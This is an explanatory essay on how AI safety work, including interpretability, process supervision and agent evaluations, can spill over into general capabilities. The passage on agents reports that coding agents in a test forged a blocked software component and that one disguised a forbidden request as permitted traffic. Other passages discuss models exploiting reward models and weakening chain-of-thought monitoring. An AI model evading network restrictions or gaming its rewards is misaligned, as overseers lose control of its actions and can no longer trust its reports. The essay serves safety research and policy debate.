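### Hendrycks's challenge

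When someone in an online discussion said that interpretability tools were a type of tool known to be very useful for capabilities, Hendrycks asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced. He thought the field's record showed safety gains with almost no spillover into capabilities. The answer was Hyena, provided it delivered what its inventors promised.

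Hyena did not meet the challenge in 2023 because it performed worse than good Transformers. K3 is much more plausibly a substantial advance, but interpretability's influence on it was far from decisive. Chan replied to the case study that other researchers had credited interpretability with capability gains before H3, but that he knew of none that had contributed to a leading model. He added that almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as models grow. Because so few advances last, he thought one could learn little from each new case, though a single lasting advance could have a very large effect.

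The capability tests that Hendrycks recommends would not have detected the spillover from induction heads, because Olsson and colleagues were explaining existing models and had no improved model to test. A different group published H3 less than ten months after their paper.

Christiano thought the spillover from interpretability was often far from zero. Part of his disagreement with Hendrycks is again about whether to count commercial value, which a good debugging tool would add.

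The record could also be a poor guide to stronger tools, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned. One researcher they consulted guessed that alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who understood models that well would probably also see how to get much more out of existing chips and data.

Developers have found most improvements to neural networks by trying changes and keeping what worked. One participant in the debate suggested that as this becomes more expensive with the largest models, developers might look to interpretability for ideas instead. They can still experiment cheaply on small models, though, as Fu and colleagues did with their two-layer ones.

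### Whether to publish

Concern about H3 was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their essay on publishing. They think there is no general answer on whether to publish interpretability research. Instead, they think researchers should judge each result by how much it would advance alignment compared with capabilities, and consider what would happen if they kept it private. A few decisions will have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

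In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares asks researchers to keep their work closed once it gives them an understanding that could significantly advance the most capable systems. He guessed in 2023 that the field was not yet close to such insights, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected a field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements first. He also thought it much more important to stop open publication of direct capabilities research.

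His position depends on researchers noticing when they have reached that point. The induction heads paper shows how hard this can be. A cautious reviewer at Anthropic might have noticed that it explained an ability every AI company wants. The reviewer would also have had to predict that people working on a rival architecture would turn the explanation into a test, and then weigh this against what other interpretability researchers could learn from it.

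Another participant in the 2023 debate thought the work on Transformer circuits, which includes induction heads, was excellent but that publishing it had probably been harmful. This person preferred to recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops, since work that attracts wide attention also attracts people who want to build better models. Nanda disagreed because he wanted interpretability to become a large academic field. He thought barriers to sharing would damage that effort, and that it mattered more than some spillover. Ngo favoured publishing almost all interpretability work and thought there were many bigger things to worry about.

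How much secrecy would hurt interpretability research depends on how the field succeeds. If one great insight will solve interpretability, a small private group might find it. Someone replying to Soares argued that success is more likely to look like good software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and make small changes. Closed research would lose most of that feedback and work. The loss seems especially serious for tools that check models, because outside auditors can't use a method they have never seen.

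### Safer and riskier topics

Researchers can choose topics that are less useful for capabilities instead of keeping results private. One reader of the case study recommended studying models' values and how to influence them. The reader contrasted activation addition, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals, with Anthropic's broad study of Transformers, which had inspired H3 and Hyena. The reader argued that broad research will tend to turn up whatever is easiest to find, and that improving capabilities is easier than alignment.

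Another participant pointed out that this conclusion doesn't follow. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable. Broad research may also reveal problems that nobody knew to look for. A steering method designed for safety can still have spillover, since a company can use reliable steering to make a product more useful.

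The advice is still helpful for comparing particular projects. Studying a model's values or testing for hidden backdoors gives engineers few clues about how to build a cheaper network. Explaining why an architecture learns well, or how a network carries out a general search for solutions, gives them more. One commenter also worried that somebody might use studies of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, to strengthen that awareness.

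The capabilities risk of research on superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, is harder to judge. Untangling the concepts would help people see what a model is representing. Hobbhahn and Chan thought the risk depended on the solution, because a method for separating the concepts in a trained network is less likely to improve capabilities than a fundamental insight into how Transformers store them. Nanda considered the problem important enough to justify the capabilities spillover.

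Some methods make a network easier to understand but worse at its task. Casper observed that this was true of most existing examples, and thought publishing them could be especially important. Another commenter suggested developing models as different as possible from the most capable ones, so that any improvements would be hard to transfer. Such models carry an alignment tax, and companies may have little reason to use them while faster and cheaper ones are available.

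### Who paid for the research

These concerns have not generally stopped funders from supporting interpretability. It took up a large part of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, and AI companies do their own interpretability research. Most of the debate has been about whether to publish the research, and nearly everyone has assumed that somebody would fund it.

A safety funder could have done little to prevent the H3 case. Anthropic did the work on induction heads itself, and Fu and colleagues thank the US National Institutes of Health, the NSF, the Office of Naval Research and many technology companies, including the chip makers TSMC and Intel. If a charity worried about spillover in 2021 had refused every interpretability grant application it received, both papers would still have appeared.

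## Step-by-step reasoning and process supervision

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, matter far more than anything that came of H3. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* in November 2026, thinks training models to reason this way has probably sped up AI progress in general. Safety researchers had promoted a related method, process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning and not only the final answer. If process supervision led to reasoning models, it would be one of the most serious cases of spillover so far.

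### Asking a model to show its working

Chain-of-thought prompting came first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt includes a similar solved problem before the question. If that solution contains only the answer, the model incorrectly outputs 27. If it includes the working, the model outputs 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Writing out the steps lets the model do more computation and use earlier results in later steps.

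Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the solved example wasn't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then asked it for the answer. Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, the OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated outputs.

| Test | Answer only | "Let's think step by step" |
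|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic problems) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Coin Flip (is the coin still heads up?) | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

Some of these gains depend on wording. When the researchers asked for the answer slightly differently, the model got 53.8 percent on Coin Flip without any reasoning. The arithmetic gains remained, and eight solved examples with their working raised the MultiArith score to 93 percent.

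Nobody had retrained the model, so the ability was already there, unused. This is a clear example of an overhang, and exploiting it took very little effort. Kojima and colleagues, who worked at the University of Tokyo and Google, wanted models to reason better and hoped others would look for more hidden abilities, so this isn't a case of safety research spilling over. Some people who worried about spillover had kept prompting ideas private, but others still found and published this one.

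### Grading each step

Process supervision has a better claim to be a safety idea. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. Outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, would reinforce that method and lead to mistakes on other math problems. Safety researchers worried more about a powerful model that learns to produce results people like by means they would never approve of.

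Stuhlmüller and Byun made the general case for process supervision in a 2022 essay, *Supervise process, not outcomes*. The same year, Jonathan Uesato, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues compared process and outcome supervision on school mathematics. Both led to about the same number of correct answers, but process supervision made models less likely to reach them through bad reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, much more human feedback and harder problems. The problems came from MATH, a test that Hendrycks had helped create. Their system worked as follows:

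1. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, with one step per line.
2. People labelled each step as positive, neutral or negative, usually stopping at the first mistake.
3. A reward model learned to predict the labels.
4. For a new problem, the reward model scored every candidate solution and picked the best.

A solution's score is the probability that all its steps are correct, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the steps' individual probabilities. Suppose one solution has three steps with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and another has 0.99, 0.99 and 0.3. The first scores 0.77 and the second 0.29, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise excellent solution a low score.

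The training data contained about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because each contained a mistake the model had missed. Smaller experiments suggested that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful. OpenAI published the whole dataset.

With this reward model choosing among the candidates, the system solved 78.2 percent of 500 MATH problems that the researchers had kept out of training. On 234 questions from recent mathematics and science exams, it got 72.9 percent right, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison is not entirely fair, but process supervision also did better in a smaller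 experiment where the data were identical.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has "a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. They argued that it is safer because people can follow the reasoning more easily, and because rewarding reasoning people endorse leaves a model less room to exploit a flawed measure of success. This is plausible, but they tested only performance. They also chose not to use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they found a better way to choose among a model's answers but did not show that process supervision produces a safer model.

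The researchers' motives were mixed too. Jan Leike, one of the ten authors, had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF. Hunter Lightman, the first author, later said he had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at math. By Hendrycks's rule, a safety researcher should have avoided the project because its main measured result was higher accuracy on hard problems.

### OpenAI's o1

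The first major reasoning model came out sixteen months later. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to make better use of its chain of thought. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12 percent. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* described the new models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. That trick only prompts a model for steps, whereas o1's training also taught it to notice its mistakes and try another approach.

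OpenAI did not say whether it had rewarded individual steps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had used process-focused training like that in the 2023 paper. *o1 a technical primer* also considers the simpler possibility that reinforcement learning taught the model to search for solutions within its chain of thought, without a separate search program.

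One of OpenAI's results does resemble the 2023 system. When a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 of o1's answers to each problem, the AIME score rose from 74 to 93 percent. OpenAI didn't disclose whether this function scored individual steps or whole answers. Either way, most of o1's improvement over GPT-4o came without this ranking.

The people overlap more clearly than the methods. OpenAI credits 21 "foundational contributors" to o1's reasoning research. *Let's Verify Step by Step* lists four of them as authors and another four in its acknowledgements. Jason Wei, who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, is also among the 21. The 2023 project evidently gave several of o1's developers practice at teaching models mathematics, though they might have got the same practice from a project with no safety rationale.

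Lightman discussed the change of method in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. His team had built "bespoke systems" for mathematics, and a model trained with the new method beat all of them. He did not say whether process supervision was one of the systems it beat. Brown, whose earlier research was on poker, traced his own interest to game-playing programs, which did much better when they had more time to compute.

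### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*, and was much more open about the training than OpenAI had been about o1. DeepSeek rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answers in the right format, but not for the quality of the reasoning. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, slightly above the score OpenAI had announced for o1.

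The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring the format reward), the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. Nobody has to identify which step went wrong. With enough attempts, helpful habits, such as checking a result, appear more often in the correct answers and so become more common. R1-Zero began to write "wait" and reconsider its work, although no one had shown it how.

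DeepSeek tried process rewards and gave three reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. They are also hard to check, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a model in training learns to exploit a reward model, for example by writing steps that look right but aren't. DeepSeek agreed that process rewards were good for ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman and colleagues had used them, but found that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra computation. It added that its failure didn't prove the method couldn't work.

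DeepSeek's success is good evidence that reasoning models didn't need process supervision. It is weaker evidence about when they would have appeared without it, since o1 had already shown that the general approach worked. DeepSeek's training data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check how much this mattered, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to a small mathematics model released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard version, so at least some of the gain didn't depend on copying o1.

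### How much of the gain belongs to safety research

Process supervision probably deserves a small share of the credit for reasoning models, because step-by-step prompting came from capabilities research and DeepSeek succeeded by rewarding final answers. The 2023 project may still have helped OpenAI build o1 somewhat sooner, through its data or what the team learned. Outsiders can't rule this out while OpenAI keeps the details of o1's training secret.

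Contributing even a small share of a very large advance can take substantial time away from safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project brought o1 forward by a month, and that getting reasoning models a month sooner brings powerful AI forward by a week. At the rate in the earlier break-even example, safety work would lose about 19 researcher-years, which is a lot for one project to make up.

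RLHF may have contributed more. DeepSeek's training algorithm is a simplified form of one that AI companies had widely used for RLHF, and by 2024 those companies had several years' experience applying reinforcement learning to language models. But the original algorithm was general-purpose, and training with a program that checks answers doesn't require human preferences.

Research on process rewards continued after DeepSeek's result, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes several newer versions, many of which no longer use human labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains the usual substitute: a model finishes the same partial solution many times, and a program counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 6 of 8 attempts succeed, the latest step gets a score of 0.75. This costs less than human labeling, but it gives up much of the original safety argument, because a step now counts as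 good when it leads to the right answer, whether or not a person would endorse it.

Process supervision may matter more for work that no program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's choice to reward results rather than reasoning steps partly to its focus on mathematics and code, and warns that this may not be enough for tasks such as creative writing. Better supervision would also help companies most on these tasks, so a new attempt at process supervision would raise the same questions about spillover.

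### The argument over negative alignment taxes

Lightman and colleagues thought the negative alignment tax was good news. Companies are under pressure to release the most capable model they can, so they may skip a safety method that makes a model worse, but they will adopt one that makes it better without being persuaded or regulated. Some alignment researchers deliberately look for safety methods that also improve models. They expect companies to keep building stronger AI whatever safety researchers do, and would like the easiest way of building it to be a safe one.

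One objection is that a method companies adopt for its performance also speeds up AI development. Suppose the world is 10 years from being able to build a dangerous AI and 12 years from being able to build an equally powerful safe one. A method with a negative alignment tax might bring both dates forward by a year. Every model that uses it would be safer and more capable, but the dangerous AI would still come two years before the safe one, and everyone would have a year less to prepare. The method helps with this problem only if it shortens that gap, and its popularity with companies is not evidence that it does.

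The size of an alignment tax also depends on what the model is compared with. RLHF seems to make a model more useful when the comparison is GPT-3 without it, but a company could use the same technique to reward only helpfulness and never refusals. Compared with that model, one trained to refuse harmful requests is less useful to some customers, so the safety part of the training still carries a tax.

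The history of process supervision also suggests that a negative alignment tax can become positive. In 2023, grading each step worked better than grading only the final answer for choosing among solutions. By 2025, DeepSeek had found that rewarding answers was better value for training, and it dropped process rewards for the same commercial reasons that were supposed to make companies adopt them. A funder who supports a method because companies will want it should ask whether they would keep it once something cheaper performed as well.

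A negative tax is not a reason to reject a project, because a method that greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe would be worth some acceleration, and wide adoption would increase its benefit. But the safety benefit needs separate evidence, which the 2023 paper did not provide.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Chains of thought came from capabilities research, but they have also been useful for safety. OpenAI hoped to read o1's reasoning for signs of behavior such as manipulating a user, and also taught the model to reason about safety rules before answering. o1-preview responded safely to 93 percent of a set of difficult harmful requests, including attempts to trick the model out of its safeguards, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o.

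Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. OpenAI therefore decided not to train o1's chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users, since a model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. This concern is in tension with the 2023 case for process supervision, which was that rewarding reasoning people approve of is safer, because such rewards may make the reasoning less informative to a monitor.

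DeepSeek's R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the company rewarded the final R1 model for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse, a small positive alignment tax that DeepSeek accepted because people preferred the result. DeepSeek also applied its safety reward to the whole response, including the reasoning, which is the kind of pressure OpenAI wanted to avoid.

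Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Tillman lists several ways to give a model more computation, and one of them, passing information through the same layers repeatedly, produces no text. If this costs less to run than long chains of thought, companies will have a reason to switch to it, and monitors will have less reasoning to read.

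## Agent scaffolding and tests of AI agents

A reasoning model only produces text, however long it works on an answer. It needs agent scaffolding to run programs, browse the web or work for hours without a person prompting it.

### How a scaffold works

Suppose somebody wants an agent to fix a program that crashes on certain dates. A minimal scaffold runs this loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, a list of tools and any notes so far.
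2. The model writes a short plan and a command, such as one that runs the program's tests.
3. The scaffold executes the command and sends back the result, perhaps an error in the function that reads dates.
4. The model adds this to its notes and writes the next command.
5. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

The model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold must send it the record of earlier actions at each step. The scaffold's code can be very short. One popular scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has about 100 lines and gives the model a single tool, a command line.

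METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a simple loop called ReAct for many of its measurements. It also uses a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action and several others propose actions. More copies then rate the proposals, and only the highest-rated action is carried out. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes OpenAI's Codex as a loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start subagents to search through code or plan the next steps.

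### Why safety researchers build agents

A chatbot can advise a criminal on stealing someone's identity, but a capable agent could carry out the whole theft. Evaluators who want to measure whether a model can carry out such tasks need to run it as an agent. Barnes's *Safety evaluations and standards for AI* describes testing whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A model that can only answer questions can't attempt any of these, so her team, which later became METR, wrote a small amount of code that let the model execute programs.

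A poor scaffold can hide a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that better scaffolding consistently improved models' results on its hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. An evaluator who uses a crude scaffold may therefore declare a model safe when a hacker with a better scaffold could use it to do real damage.

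Agents also misbehave in ways that chatbots can't. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents with all internet access blocked except the connection to the model. When some agents couldn't download a software component, they forged one. An agent built on Google's Gemini disguised a forbidden request as permitted traffic. The block held, and the researchers learned from these attempts what to guard against.

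In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano also favoured agents because, he argued, building AI out of readable steps is unusually safe. An agent such as AutoGPT, an early scaffold for GPT-4, pursues its goal through steps that a person could follow and would probably approve of. If scaffolds work well, people can also reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which Christiano thought were less likely to be secretly deceptive.

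Oliver Habryka replied that AutoGPT didn't work. He expected developers to train models end to end on complicated tasks and reward them for results, which would make the agents hard to audit. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. The success of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 suggests that Habryka was right about the training. Christiano was right that models trained this way would still write plans and use tools made for people, but training on results creates less pressure for a model's written steps to describe accurately what it is doing.

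### The case for leaving agents alone

The objection to this work is that evaluators need the same agents that companies want to sell. A chatbot can draft a script, but an agent can also test it and fix the bugs, which is much closer to replacing a programmer. Testing with a weak agent may give evaluators false reassurance, but publishing a strong one may help everyone else build better agents.

Evaluators who keep their agent private usually still publish the test. Developers can then measure their progress on it, compete for the highest score and train models on similar tasks. Many companies already cite SWE-Bench Pro, the test that Dan and colleagues repaired, when they announce new models.

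One reply is that evaluators should build only what others are about to build anyway. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, a commenter gave the example of ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT that somebody had told to destroy humanity. The commenter thought that if people were going to try this soon, testing it first under controlled conditions was an improvement, but that building a much better version that nobody would otherwise have tried was probably a bad idea. Evaluators can't always tell in advance which of these they are doing, and a test meant to give early warning has to go somewhat beyond what people are already doing.

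### Christiano's overhang argument

Christiano thought that speeding up progress on agents might do no net harm. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models but, he suggested, perhaps only millions on agents. If agents turned out to matter, this neglect would leave an overhang of easy improvements, which he called "dry tinder". Once commercial incentives grew, investment would rise sharply and performance would jump. Earlier work would use up the easy improvements, making later progress slower and less abrupt.

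He put rough numbers on this. Better agents that brought AI forward by a day in 2023 would give back about half a day later, he guessed, though he had sympathy for anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that a day of safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study the real dangers. In units of one 2023 day, the trade is:

net effect = −1 + (days returned × value of a later day)

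If later days are worth twice as much as the day lost, regaining half a day cancels the loss. Regaining nothing means losing the whole day, and regaining 0.9 days gives a net gain worth 0.8 of a day. Christiano thought later days might be worth even more for policy, because governments respond to what AI can visibly do.

He was therefore ambivalent about faster progress on agents. He strongly discouraged people from speeding it up as a way to improve safety, partly because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He wanted to defend sharing information about what agents can do. ARC Evals (now METR) had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without releasing the transcripts or the details of its agents, and he wanted it to share more. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the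 harm from the acceleration it would cause.

Some of that benefit doesn't depend on the overhang argument. Companies and governments that underestimate AI will take too few precautions. Christiano thought outsiders would learn more from published tests than the developers would, since the developers already had a good sense of their own models. Another participant, who was less sure that faster progress on agents was harmless, thought this was enough to justify a good deal of sharing.

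### Ngo's reply

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo quotes the "dry tinder" passage as an example of reasoning that led safety researchers astray. In his view, the most basic model of progress is that doing things earlier lets people do more later. He adds that Christiano's own best-known work predicts that AI will gradually speed up AI research, in which case the effects of an early push should compound.

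Ngo is more worried about people's habit of assuming that later progress will be limited by whichever input they haven't yet decided to speed up. He calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". His examples include people in AI policy who worked to make US visas easier for AI researchers to get, and others who were considering a Europe-wide AI project.

Christiano had anticipated part of this. He mentioned the claim that momentum makes early acceleration worse, and said that theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggested the opposite, but that a full answer would take a longer digression. He also noted that the time returned must average zero across all the inputs to AI progress, because bringing everything forward by a day brings powerful AI forward by exactly a day. He put software above that average and computer chips well below it, so his argument can't justify speeding up every input.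 Ngo's complaint still applies to a community in which each person decides that their own input is above the average.

Compounding is the weaker half of Ngo's reply, at least if growth is ordinary exponential growth. A one-off gain then saves a fixed amount of time, as Shah's earlier example showed, and its effect depends on whether companies would soon have made the same improvement anyway. For early agents, they probably would have. According to Christiano, several people independently developed tools like AutoGPT before such tools worked well, and companies have since invested heavily in agents, as he expected. This shows that the early work made little lasting difference, but nobody has shown that it slowed later progress, which the trade requires. And if AI starts to speed up its own development, a possibility Ngo says Christiano now takes seriously, a return of half a day looks optimistic.

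### How Open Philanthropy handled the problem

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of agents on consequential real-world tasks, with grants of $300,000 to $3 million. It acknowledged a plausible argument that such tests would speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were larger. It refused to consider projects mainly meant to design better agents, such as ReAct. It accepted that some grantees would improve agents incidentally, because a new test has to be tried on at least one agent.

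Ajeya Cotra, who ran the programme, expected it to shorten timelines. Before launching it, she asked 47 experienced people working on AI risk whether it would do more good than harm, and she reported the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023). She was worried about the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people could each take a risky action, the one who most overestimates its value is likely to go ahead. Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, 4 had no idea, and 1 leaned negative.

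Habryka leaned positive on this work but would have objected to a $5 million training run on game environments. Nate Soares had no idea whether the work was positive overall. He feared the tests would give people a false sense of security, and thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a test found dangerous abilities.

The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wasn't overriding its colleagues, though it can't show how much the programme would speed up AI. Cotra chose whom to survey, and 17 of them didn't reply. She is married to Christiano, so she made ARC Evals ineligible to apply.

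By July 2024 the programme had made $25 million in grants. Some went to tests of specific dangers, such as the $400,000 for a hacking test described in Open Philanthropy's *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*. Others were closer to general capabilities. *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* (2024) objected to two that went to professors who build agents. One was $1,045,620 for a project by Karthik Narasimhan of Princeton to test software engineering. Narasimhan had co-written the paper on ReAct, which the programme had used as its example of what it would not fund. The other was $547,452 for a project by Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon to test office work. Neubig had co-founded a company to develop OpenDevin, an open-source programming agent now called OpenHands.

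Open Philanthropy had foreseen this. Max Nadeau, who worked on the programme, told applicants in a webinar that they would need to put some effort into building a capable agent but should focus mostly on measurement. His slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, suggested keeping some tests unreleased to limit the risk.

A commenter named Owen thought a funder could reasonably pay someone for useful work even if that person's other work was harmful, and that it was unusually easy to check whether someone had delivered a benchmark. He worried more that a good benchmark gives developers a target. But he expected them to have comparable targets anyway, whereas the public had few other ways to learn what agents could do. This is a fair defence of the two grants. Agent builders are also likely to know where agents fail, which helps them write a test that lasts.

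The successor programme in 2025 was narrower. Open Philanthropy wanted tests directly relevant to global catastrophes, and preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to tests of general ones, such as programming. By then the UK and US governments' AI safety institutes had used two tests from the first round to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Open Philanthropy also wanted test authors to keep some questions private, though the stated reason was to keep the answers out of models' training data.

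Narrowing the subject didn't remove the spillover. One of the abilities Open Philanthropy most wanted to measure was AI research itself, which it noted companies have strong economic reasons to improve. Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* (2024) records that the first programme had already granted $1,052,500 for a test of this kind. An accurate test of whether AI can automate AI research is one of the most useful warnings a government could have, but a company trying to automate that research could also use the test to track its progress.

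### How much the scaffold contributes

If scaffolds account for much of what agents can do, then a safety researcher who builds a good one could speed up AI considerably. Several groups have tested this by running the same models in different scaffolds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, combined five models with four scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the agents solved:

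| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold for a model averages about 9 tasks, compared with 31 between the best and worst model in a scaffold. No scaffold made DeepSeek V4 Pro competitive with the leading models. But the scaffold can change which leading model scores higher, since Claude beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but solved only half as many tasks in PI. On the study's other two tests, where the models scored closer together, the average gaps between models and between scaffolds were both around 10 percentage points.

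Some of the differences come from ordinary faults. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck waiting for commands that never finished. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3. A company that sells agents would notice such problems quickly, even without help from safety researchers.

Dan and colleagues found even smaller effects on ordinary programming tasks. They ran three models in three scaffolds, and the gap between a model's best and worst results was 0.9, 1.7 or 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The choice of model explained 2.7 percent of the variation in success, and the scaffold explained 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from differences between tasks and from chance. These models already solved the great majority of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

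The most direct evidence about evaluators' own agents comes from METR. It compared its general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models. METR estimated how long a task each agent could complete. When it repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7 percent of the time and Codex beat Triframe 14.5 percent of the time, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR cautions that people normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and that its own adaptations of them were rough.

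In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on a public leaderboard and found instead that, at a given price, the scaffold explained more of the variation in performance than the model did. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost, a saving they compare to two years of progress in making models cheaper to run.

Several features of their data make scaffolds look important. Many of the scaffolds were designed specifically for the test and may not work as well elsewhere, and they were compared with only one general-purpose scaffold. Adjusting for price probably also hides part of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more. But other research supports the finding about cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most 8 points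 but changed the amount of text it processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Cheaper agents matter for spillover because companies can sell them more widely and run more of them on their own research.

### What outside work could have added

Scaffolds seem to have mattered more for earlier models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results from one widely used programming test. GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent, and part of that smaller range may be due to the difference between the two models.

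The gains from better scaffolds in the same survey can be roughly converted into months of model progress. In a single scaffold, the score rose from 49.0 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2 percent with Opus 4, released about seven months later, or roughly 3.5 points a month. At that rate, the gain from choosing the better scaffold was equal to four or five months of model progress for GPT-4o and less than six weeks for the Opus models.

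The six-week figure is the gap between a good scaffold and a bad one on a single test. It would be a large effect for one project, since even 1.8 days was enough to cancel the benefit in the earlier break-even example. But the spillover from an evaluator's scaffold is only its improvement over what companies would otherwise have used, and it lasts only until they would have had that improvement anyway. METR's comparison suggests that its own scaffolds had almost no spillover in early 2026. OpenHands is a stronger candidate for spillover, since it solved five more tasks with Claude on Terminal-Bench 4 than Claude Code did, though it did slightly worse than Claude Code on the other two tests. Its developers were trying to build a better agent, however, so most of its effect isn't a side effect of safety research.

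All these experiments compare one working agent with another, so they don't measure the value of the basic loop. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would look amazing next to a model with no tools. ReAct came from researchers at Princeton and Google who wanted more capable models, and others developed similar tools independently. If safety researchers had invented the loop instead, they might deserve a great deal of blame or credit.

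Companies can also train a model inside its own scaffold, which an outside evaluator usually can't afford to do. This limits how much a published scaffold can improve the best products. Published tests aren't limited in this way, because a company can train its next model on similar tasks whatever scaffold it uses. Open Philanthropy's rule against funding better agents may therefore have guarded against the smaller risk. The tests it funded had more potential both to speed up AI progress and to help people see it coming.

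## Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Ajeya Cotra had to ask her colleagues to guess whether tests of AI agents would do more harm than good. A measurement would be better, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, appears at first to provide one. It examines whether the models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the most capable ones. If so, a company can train a bigger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to. Dan Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper.

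### How the test works

The method has three steps:

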